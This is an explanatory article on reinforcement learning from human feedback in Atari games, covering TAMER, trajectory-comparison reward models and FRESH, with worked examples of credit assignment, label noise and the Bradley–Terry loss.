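# Training Atari Agents from Noisy Human Feedback: TAMER, Trajectory Comparisons and FRESH

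## Reward, Atari games and the kinds of human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a video game, the reward normally comes from the score. Since 2008, researchers have also trained game-playing agents on people's judgements of the agents' play, either instead of the score or in addition to it. The person giving these judgements, called the trainer, may be an expert, a volunteer or a paid contractor.

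Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed from 2008, learns to predict a trainer's real-time ratings. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) applied it to an Atari game in *Deep TAMER*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward to people's choices between short video clips. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, trained a network on labels of "good" and "bad" and added its output to the game's own reward. Human judgements arrive late, contain mistakes and sometimes contradict each other, and the three methods rest on different assumptions about how much this matters.

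### A game of Bowling

The Atari game Bowling is a convenient example because both Warnell and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used it. It went on sale around March 1979, according to Atari Archive. A game has ten rounds with up to two rolls in each. The player moves a bowler up or down at the end of the lane, releases the ball, and can make it spin up or down once while it rolls. In both papers the agent has four actions: up, down, fire and no action. The current emulator has six by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Bowling* page, because it adds fire combined with up and fire combined with down. The game sits idle and gives no reward until the player presses fire.

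At each time step the agent observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, and receives a new state and a *reward*. The state is the information the agent has when it chooses. Warnell and colleagues used the two most recent screens in greyscale, at about 20 steps a second. A single screen would not show which way the ball is moving. The agent chooses according to a *policy*, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The *environment reward*, which the game supplies, is the change in the score since the previous step.

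On most steps in Bowling that change is zero. According to *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, a turn spans more than 200 frames and its points come only at the end. The points for a strike, in which the first roll knocks down all ten pins, take longer still. By the usual rules of ten-pin bowling, a strike earns ten points plus the pins of the next two rolls. Xiao and colleagues explain that the game adds nothing for a strike until the end of the following turn, when it adds the points for both turns together. Suppose an agent bowls a strike in turn three and then knocks down four pins and three pins in turn four. The strike is worth 17 points and turn four is worth 7, so the score does not change after the strike and rises by 24 at the end of turn four, just after two mediocre rolls.

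Sources disagree on the highest possible score. Warnell and colleagues give 270, assuming that the game allows no extra balls after the tenth round. The Farama Foundation and Atari Archive both give 300, and Atari Archive describes the bonus rolls that make it possible. The difference matters little, since the human tester in the usual comparison averaged about 155.

Because rewards come late, an agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to aim. Its goal is instead the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

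$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 200 steps from now counts for about 0.13 of a point earned now.

The *Q-function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of those Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

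$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the bowler stands slightly below the best position, and the Q-values are 8 for up, 6 for fire, and 5 each for down and no action. A policy that chooses among the four actions uniformly at random has a state value of 6, so the advantage is 2 for up, 0 for fire, and −1 for each of the other two. If the policy improves until it nearly always presses up, the state value rises towards the Q-value of up, and the advantage of up shrinks towards zero, even though the action is as good as before. Several later disputes about what a trainer's praise means hinge on the fact that an action's advantage depends on the current policy.

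### What a deep Q-network does with late rewards

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to play from nothing but screen images and the score. The network takes the last four screens, shrunk and in greyscale, and outputs an estimated Q-value for every action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. It stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory, draws random batches of stored steps, and moves each estimate towards a target:

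$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. When $r$ is zero, the target consists entirely of the network's own estimate. The targets contain new information about the score only at steps where it changes, and updates must pass that information back, step by step, to the action that earned the points. In Bowling that action comes dozens of steps before the reward, and after a strike the player also aims and rolls again before the reward arrives. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a reward. Rare rewards cause a different problem. *RUDDER* describes Venture as a game in which the player earns points only by picking up a treasure. An agent that has not yet found one has no useful targets to learn from.

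DQN beat earlier methods on six of the seven games in the 2013 paper and an expert human on three. It did poorly at Bowling, which was not one of the seven. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports Bowling scores of 23.1 for random play, 42.4 for DQN and 154.8 for a human, so DQN closed about 15 per cent of the gap between random and human play. Warnell and colleagues report that newer methods still had no successful policy for the game after 50 to 100 million training steps, "probably due to the sparse reward signal". Since random play already earns 23 points, rewards in Bowling are not all that rare, and the delay before they arrive seems at least as good an explanation.

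Mnih and colleagues may have made this worse by replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They did this so that one set of learning settings would suit all games, but warned that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. If the 24 points in the example above arrive in a single step, they count as 1, while two turns that knock down one pin each count as 2 in total.

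The human-feedback papers compared their methods with those described above. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that a 2020 system succeeded in 57 Atari games.

### Few judgements, many states

A trainer who sees a strike knows at once that the throw was good, so human feedback could guide the agent before the points arrive. But having the trainer reward every step would take too long. At 20 steps a second, 50 million steps amount to almost 700 hours of play. The trainers in the Deep TAMER experiment gave roughly 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes. At that pace, rating 50 million steps separately would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and their own method uses feedback on less than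 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with the game.

A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to the judgements they have and then use to score behaviour that nobody has judged. If a trainer approves of releasing the ball from the middle of the lane, the model should also give a high score to a release two pixels higher, or with a different set of pins standing. Xiao and colleagues point out that a neural network produces an output for any input, including screens unlike anything in its training data, and that the output may then be arbitrary. Generalisation also spreads mistakes, because one wrong judgement affects the predicted reward on every screen that resembles the one the trainer saw.

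Trainers can give feedback in several forms. A *rating* is a positive or negative signal given while watching the agent play, as in TAMER. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two recorded clips is better, or that they are equal; Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A *good-or-bad label*, used in FRESH, marks a single action or state in a recorded game. FRESH trainers may also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of the recording.

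The trainer doesn't have to play well to give any of these forms of feedback. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) write in their survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, that rating an agent requires only that the trainer judge its behaviour accurately. That is still demanding, and people fail at it in different ways that need different remedies.

### How judgements go wrong

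Delay affects ratings more than other kinds of feedback. The trainers in the Deep TAMER experiment tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were rating. At 20 steps a second, the agent has taken another 40 to 80 steps by then. A program that credited each rating to the latest action would mostly reward the agent for standing still while the ball rolls. Recorded play avoids the problem of reaction time, because the judgement applies to whatever clip or frame was on the screen. However, a clip of one or two seconds may end before the ball reaches the pins, and so not show the result of the throw.

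A trainer makes a random slip when they know the right answer but press the wrong key, or when their attention wanders. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the trainer answers a comparison at random, however obvious the right answer is. Half of those random answers will be correct by luck, so under this assumption about one answer in twenty will be wrong even on the easiest pairs.

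Repetition cures slips. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called Advise, which assumes that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, one label gives a probability of 0.80, and a surplus of three labels gives more than 0.98. This works if the trainer's mistakes are independent and the trainer is right more than half the time.

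Systematic bias breaks the second condition. Suppose a trainer mistakenly believes that spin spoils a throw and so labels every spin "wrong". After three such labels, the same formula gives a probability below 0.02 that the spin was good, and further labels lower it. More generally, suppose each judgement of an action is the sum of its true quality $q$, a constant bias $b$ and a random slip $e$ with average zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent judgements is then $q + b$ plus a random part of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging a hundred judgements shrinks the random part to a tenth of its size for a single judgement but leaves $b$ unchanged. Fitting a reward model has a similar effect, because a single function has to fit conflicting judgements of similar screens, so it also reduces random error but not systematic bias.

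With several trainers, part of the bias shows up as disagreement. Pooling their judgements cancels some of the error when one trainer dislikes spin and another overrates it, but doesn't help when everyone dislikes spin. Some disagreement is only about the rating scale. A strict trainer and a lenient one may give the same throw opposite ratings and still agree on which of two throws was better. This is one reason to expect differences in scale to affect comparisons less than ratings. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that the instructions given to trainers can change it. Some apparent disagreement between trainers may therefore come from how an experimenter worded the task.

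Trainers may also come to expect more of the agent as it improves. A throw that knocks down seven pins looks promising while the agent is still rolling balls into the gutter, but careless once it bowls strikes regularly. Xiao and colleagues allow for this by letting the labels for the same state and action change during training. Zhang and colleagues discuss the more specific possibility that trainers judge an action relative to the agent's current policy, so that their feedback behaves like the advantage and fades as the agent improves. Averaging the early praise and the late complaint doesn't help, because both were accurate by the trainer's standard at the time and their mean is a judgement the trainer never held. An algorithm has to discount old judgements or take account of how good the agent was when it received them.

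Finally, a trainer may want something other than a high score. Christiano and colleagues had people train a simulated robot to do a backflip and an agent in a driving game to keep pace with the traffic. Many of the driving judgements would count as errors if experimenters graded them against the game's score, even though the trainers made no mistake. Label noise is the difference between a judgement and the one that an accurate trainer *with the same goal* would have given, and the backflip had no score that could serve as a reference. Even a trainer who wants a high score may rightly depart from the timing of the environment reward, for example by praising a strike in a bowling game when the pins fall instead of a turn later. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback sometimes led to better results than the true reward, and they suggest that people may supply a reward that is easier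 to learn from. Experimenters who count every departure from the score as noise would also count this helpful feedback as noise.

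## 2008–2015: TAMER learns to predict a trainer's ratings

Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to let people with no programming skills teach an agent a task by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Earlier researchers had treated such ratings as ordinary reward, which the agent should maximize over the long run. A TAMER agent instead learns to predict how the trainer would rate each available action, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It ignores the game's score. Once its predictions are good enough, the agent can continue without the trainer.

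### From a key press to an action

TAMER starts from the idea that a trainer's ratings come from a hidden function $H(s,a)$, which gives the trainer's opinion of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent builds an estimate of it, $\hat H(s,a)$. In the early experiments this estimate was a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state and the action:

$$\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$$

In Tetris, Knox and Stone described the board with about 22 numbers: the height of each column, the height of the tallest column, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The features of a move are the changes it makes to these numbers. If a trainer keeps punishing moves that leave holes, the weight on holes becomes negative, and the agent then avoids leaving holes even on boards it hasn't seen before.

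At every time step the program does the following:

1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step, counting approval as +1 and disapproval as −1. Pressing a key several times makes the rating stronger.
2. If the total $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with its prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
3. It reads the new state, computes $\hat H$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

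The program skips the second step when $h$ is zero, because a silent trainer may be satisfied, be looking elsewhere, or have stopped training.

The third step contains no random exploration, unlike the deep Q-network of the previous section, and Knox and Stone found that they rarely needed any. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it until the action's predicted rating drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. This doesn't lead the agent to good actions that the trainer doesn't know about. $\hat H$ only needs to rank the actions in each state in the same order as $H$, so its predictions needn't match the size of the trainer's ratings.

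### Matching a rating to a moment

In this version of Tetris, an action is the complete placement of a piece, and the agent makes fewer than one placement a second. A trainer has time to rate each one, so the 2008 program credited every rating to the placement before it. Many tasks move too fast for this method. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it takes several more actions before a trainer can react to one and press a key.

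Their solution was to spread each rating over the recent past. Let $g(x)$ be a probability density for the trainer's delay, meaning how likely it is that a rating refers to something that happened $x$ seconds ago. A step that began $t_i$ seconds ago and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago then gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} g(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer was rating that step. The credits add up to 1. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, proposed a gamma distribution for the delay, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail, because it resembles the reaction times that psychologists measure when people search a display and press a button. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used something cruder, a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

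Suppose a trainer presses the approval key just as a step of Mountain Car ends. The latest step lies between 0 and 0.15 seconds ago, too recent for a human reaction, and gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the delay window for 0.1 of the window's 0.4 seconds and gets 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. The program fits the rating to the sum of its predictions for these steps, weighted by credit. This amounts to minimising the squared error

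$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

and the update in the 2009 paper is one small move down the slope of this loss:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)\sum_i c_i f(s_i,a_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If all predictions start at zero, the three steps have unrelated features of unit length and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then one approval raises the three predictions by 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375.

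A single rating can't separate the three steps, since any combination of predictions with a weighted sum of 1 fits it perfectly. Separating them takes many ratings in which the same actions turn up at different distances from the key press. (Deep TAMER, the 2017 successor, changed the loss so that it compares the rating with each step's prediction separately.)

If each rating refers to one step and the delay follows $g$, the average rating after a given run of steps is the weighted sum $\sum_i c_i H(s_i,a_i)$. The true function $H$ therefore gives the lowest expected error, and random errors average out. TAMER thus assumes one hidden rating function, a known delay distribution, and errors that are not consistently too high or too low.

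Knox and Stone expected trainers to sometimes rate a whole manoeuvre instead of one step, but thought this would do little harm because TAMER already spreads credit over neighbouring steps. A wrong delay distribution is more serious. If a trainer typically takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the uniform distribution above gives all the credit to steps that came after the one the trainer meant, and collecting more ratings only reinforces the error. Knox and colleagues suggested first measuring each trainer's reaction time on a separate search task, then adjusting the distribution to fit.

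Knox and colleagues also doubted that $H$ stays fixed. They conjectured that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, as in the bowling example of the previous section. To handle this, TAMER learns from each rating as it arrives, so that new ratings gradually overwrite old ones. That helps with slow changes in standards, but it doesn't help an agent tell a trainer who has become stricter from one who has made a mistake.

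### Why the discount factor is zero

TAMER maximises only the predicted rating of its next action, not the discounted return. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. In the terms of the previous section, $\hat H$ serves as both the reward model and the Q-function.

TAMER does not add up predicted future ratings, because Knox and Stone think a rating already includes the trainer's forecast of an action's consequences. In draughts, the environment reward stays at zero until somebody wins, but a human trainer who sees a careless move disapproves at once, before any piece is lost, because the trainer expects it to lead to defeat. Adding up predicted future ratings would count those consequences again at every step.

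If the argument is right, most of the credit-assignment problem disappears, because the agent only has to work out which behaviour within a window of a second or so the trainer was rating. The rest is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples and is usually much easier than reinforcement learning.

This approach relies on the trainer to foresee where each move leads. A trainer who can't do this gives poor labels, and the agent can't correct them from experience. The agent also learns only which action the trainer prefers in each state, not the goal those actions serve. Knox and colleagues proposed the idea as an untested conjecture in 2009, and the researchers who developed COACH, a rival algorithm, later disputed it.

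### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. According to Knox and Stone's published instructions, the non-technical trainers could expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. An experimenter told them to rate a placement only once it was complete, and suggested praising rare good moves heavily. The AI researchers were competing for a bottle of vodka or a dinner. Everyone practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the results of the third.

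By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Most trainers stopped rating by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. Knox and Stone set this against published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
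| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was by far the fastest to reach a decent level, but its peak was thousands of times lower than that of the best methods. Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size of their updates caused the low peak. They also considered that 22 features might be enough to describe an excellent policy but too few to describe a trainer's ratings. TAMER's speed advantage depends somewhat on which rival it is compared with. An earlier version of the relational program had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its creators rejected it because it then forgot what it had learned.

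The Mountain Car comparison is fairer, because Knox and Stone ran the competing algorithm, Sarsa, themselves and tuned it extensively. Sarsa is a standard reinforcement learning method that learns Q-values from the environment reward, which here was −1 for every time step until the car reached the goal. Knox and Stone tuned one version to do well over the first 3 episodes and another over 20. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice.

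On average, the TAMER agents beat the version of Sarsa tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes and performed about as well as it after that. Agents trained by the best five trainers consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

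These results support the claim that ratings reduce the amount of experience the agent needs. They are weaker evidence about total effort, because the episode count leaves out what the trainers had to learn. Knox and Stone asked the technically trained participants to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route to the goal. The trainers also knew which score to maximise, and in Mountain Car they could see within a second or so whether an action had helped. Bowling would be a harder case because the pins fall long after the throw.

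### What people mean by a reward

The instructions for Mountain Car warned trainers not to rate an action that they expected but had not yet seen, because an earlier study had suggested that many people do this. In that study, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent learned by ordinary Q-learning from the sum of human and environment reward, and trainers could click on an object to attach a reward to it. Knox and colleagues recount that when the agent was facing an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of 18 people rewarded that object, although the agent had never touched it. From this and from interviews, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that many people were using reward as guidance, rewarding what the agent was about to do.

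TAMER's delay distribution cannot account for such ratings, because it assigns credit only to past steps. If a trainer praises the car for the turn it is about to make, the program credits the steps before the turn, when the car may have been going the wrong way. Knox and colleagues thought an agent could benefit from guidance if it displayed its plans, but saw no obvious way to divide a rating between the past and the future. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave trainers a way to suggest actions in addition to rewarding them.

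Trainers in the kitchen study also tended to give positive rewards. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over all of training, 69.8 per cent of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone then checked 46 of their own trainers from Tetris and Mountain Car experiments. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game were positive overall.

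### Agents that go round in circles

Generosity does little harm to a myopic agent. If a trainer adds the same bonus $b$ to the rating of every action, every prediction rises by $b$ and the ranking stays the same. A far-sighted agent is in trouble, however, when the task is *episodic*, which means that it ends and starts afresh, for example when the agent reaches a goal. Over an episode of $T$ steps the bonus is worth

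$$b + \gamma b + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} b = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

and this grows with $T$, so the agent gains by never finishing.

For example, suppose an agent is five steps from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and presses the key ten times when the agent arrives, but says nothing when the agent steps back. The agent can walk straight to the goal, or it can take two steps forward and two steps back for ever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the two choices are worth

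$$\text{goal: } 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 10 \times 0.99^4 \approx 13.5$$

$$\text{circle: } \frac{1 + 0.99}{1 - 0.99^4} \approx 50.5$$

The agent circles, and the trainer would have to press the key 49 times on arrival to make the goal more attractive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the goal is worth 10.0 and circling 5.5, so the agent goes to the goal. With $\gamma = 0$, it compares only the immediate rewards, +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it goes forward every time.

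In 2012, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the problem of "positive circuits" and looked for it in two experiments. First they used the rating models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as the reward for new agents with different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$ all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 all but one did. The agents collected *more* predicted approval than before but never reached the top of the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five went in circles.

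The trainers had been teaching myopic agents, though, and might have rated far-sighted ones differently. So in the second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, with its discount factor set to one of five values from the start. Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose, and the difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ was statistically significant ($p = 0.0006$). The trainers did adapt, since at $\gamma = 0$ all of them gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and above most gave more blame. One trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, the agent could find a loop with a positive total rating in 35 of the 42 finished rating models.

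These findings support a zero discount factor for a different reason from the original argument, which concerned what ratings mean. The circling shows only that a far-sighted agent fails when people rate generously and the task can end. To separate the two reasons, Knox and Stone removed the ending. In a new version of the grid task, an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and kept collecting ratings. A generous extra rating of $b$ per step then adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted return whatever the agent does, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal.

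With this change, the 107 trainers did about equally well at every discount factor up to 0.99. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. It seems that an agent can learn about the goal itself from ratings if it looks far enough ahead.

The grid had only 30 cells, however, so the program could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. This isn't feasible in large tasks, so most algorithms focus on states near the agent's current position. When Knox and Stone tried such an algorithm at $\gamma = 0.99$, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the full calculation. They again attributed the problem to trainers' generosity. Values start at zero and praise raises them, so the agent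 values familiar places above unvisited ones and stays near where it started. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning to further research.

### Adding the environment reward

The Tetris results suggest using ratings to bring an agent quickly to a decent level and the environment reward to take it further. The simplest way to combine the two is to add them, but Knox and colleagues had objected to this in 2009. A rating is a judgement of long-term value and a point is a reward for one moment, so their sum measures neither. Adding them also requires deciding how many points a trainer's key press is worth, which depends on the game and probably on the trainer.

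Starting in 2010, Knox and Stone compared several ways of combining TAMER with reinforcement learning, under the name TAMER+RL. A person first trains a TAMER agent. A reinforcement learning agent then learns from the environment reward $r$ with help from the finished model $\hat H$. A weight $\beta$, which shrinks over time, controls the model's influence. In *reward shaping*, the agent learns from $r + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ instead of $r$. In *action biasing*, it learns its Q-values from $r$ alone but chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$. In *control sharing*, it takes TAMER's preferred action with probability $\beta$ and otherwise follows its own policy.

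In his dissertation, *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox (2012) reports that action biasing and control sharing consistently did better than learning from the ratings or the environment reward alone. Both techniques use the ratings to influence which actions the agent tries, while the agent learns the value of those actions from the environment reward. Early on, when the Q-values are all close to zero, the trainer's opinion determines the choice. If the trainer was wrong about an action, the agent finds out from the score, and the mistake has less influence as $\beta$ falls. Reward shaping adds the mistake to the reward that the agent is learning to maximise. It can also bring back the circling problem, which Xiao and colleagues ran into with FRESH.

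In this first form of TAMER+RL, the trainer had to finish before reinforcement learning began. In 2012 Knox and Stone let the trainer step in at any time, such as when the agent got stuck. A single weight that shrank on a fixed schedule would no longer work, because late ratings would count for almost nothing. They instead let the weight vary across parts of the task, so that it rose where the trainer had recently given ratings and faded elsewhere.

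## 2017: Christiano et al. learn a reward from compared clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained Atari agents using human comparisons of recorded clips. A TAMER trainer watches the agent live and has to react within a second or so, but these trainers saw two clips side by side and only had to decide which was better, without that time pressure. The researchers fitted a reward model to the trainers' choices, and the agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward, without ever receiving the game's score.

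### Earlier work with comparisons

The idea of learning a reward from comparisons was already several years old. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an agent demonstrate one complete run at a time, which an expert ranked above or below the best run so far. Their program scored each run with a weighted sum of the fractions of time the agent had spent in different kinds of situation. It learned good policies for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment after about 15 rankings. However, the expert was a formula that always ranked correctly. Akrour and colleagues expected real preferences to be noisy but left the effect of the noise to later research.

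Complete runs take a long time to watch. Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used short clips instead, mostly 10 or 20 time steps long. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, which makes them easier to compare fairly. The learning program chose which pairs to show the expert. In Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen pairs gave better results than 500 random ones, but on two of the four test problems the choice of pairs made little difference. The expert was again a program, but it sometimes made mistakes, mostly when the two clips were hard to tell apart.

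Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) noticed in *Programming by Feedback* that a learning program can affect how often its trainer errs. In their simulations, a program that underestimated the trainer's competence learned more slowly. It therefore showed poor runs for longer, and because poor runs are hard to rank, the simulated trainer made more mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to much harder tasks. Their reward model was a deep network that took screen images as input, instead of a weighted sum of hand-made features. Most of their trainers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read only a short description of the task. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips lasted only one to two seconds. They also stopped requiring both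 clips to start from the same state, since that requires resetting the game to any chosen position. One clip may therefore look better only because the agent was already in a better position when the clip began.

### Three processes at once

The method consists of three processes that run in parallel:

1. The agent plays the game. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and the agent adjusts its policy to increase the discounted sum of these rewards.
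2. A selection program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a trainer, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A fitting program adjusts the reward model to agree with the comparisons collected so far.

None of the processes waits for the others, so the agent can play thousands of steps while a trainer looks at one pair.

The Atari agents learned with *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which maintains a policy and an estimate of each state's value. A2C makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the estimate predicted, and less likely if it led to less. Christiano and colleagues preferred this family of algorithms because they wanted a method that could cope with the reward model changing during training. The discount factor was 0.99, so their agents took account of rewards many steps ahead, unlike TAMER's.

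In the Atari experiments, the reward model took the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output a single number. Its input didn't include the agent's action. Christiano and colleagues covered the score display so that the network couldn't use the score. The end of a game can give the agent information about the goal without any human feedback, so they also hid lost lives and game endings and presented play as one continuous game.

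### From choices to rewards

A trainer's choice is not a number, so the fitting program needs a formula that connects choices to rewards. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1 and clip 2. The model assumes that the trainer prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, the trainer is equally likely to choose either clip. If clip 1's sum is higher by 1, the trainer chooses it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings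 predicts how likely one is to beat the other. A difference of one unit of summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The fitting program then looks for the reward model that makes the trainers' actual choices most probable. It minimises the *cross-entropy loss*

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the trainer preferred clip 1, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. If the trainer declared a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards pairs that the trainer couldn't compare.

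Suppose the model predicts a total reward for clip 1 that is 1 higher than for clip 2. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the trainer prefers clip 1, 1.31 if the trainer prefers clip 2, and 0.81 if the trainer calls a tie. For a tie, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two predicted totals are equal, so ties train the model to assign equal total reward to clips that may look different.

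When trainers compare two clips, they don't indicate which moment decided their choice. If a trainer prefers clip 1, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of all its steps by the same amount, including those where nothing happened. The model needs many comparisons to learn which steps matter. Screens with an exploding ship appear mostly in rejected clips, whereas screens with an empty sky appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so the upward and downward pushes on their predicted reward largely cancel. TAMER has a similar problem with the steps inside its delay window, but with clips the program has an exact record of which steps the trainer saw.

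Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. If the model added 5 to the reward of every step, both sums would rise equally, since the clips have the same length, and no prediction would change. The program therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero. In a game that ends, a constant bonus could make agents circle as Knox and Stone's did. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games for a different reason, but this also protects their agents from the problem.

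### Allowing for random answers

In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between the clips grows. At a difference of 10, a trainer should prefer the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the answer. This is why Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 per cent of answers are random. With half of those going to each clip, the probability becomes

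$$P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05$$

This probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows what happens when the model favours clip 1 and the trainer chooses clip 2. The cost is the comparison's contribution to the loss, and the pull is the slope of that cost, which measures how strongly the label draws the two sums back towards each other.

| Predicted difference | Cost without correction | Cost with correction | Pull without correction | Pull with correction |
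|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The correction caps the loss from a label that contradicts the model's prediction at $-\ln 0.05 = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. Without it, the loss would grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the difference between the two clips' predicted total rewards.

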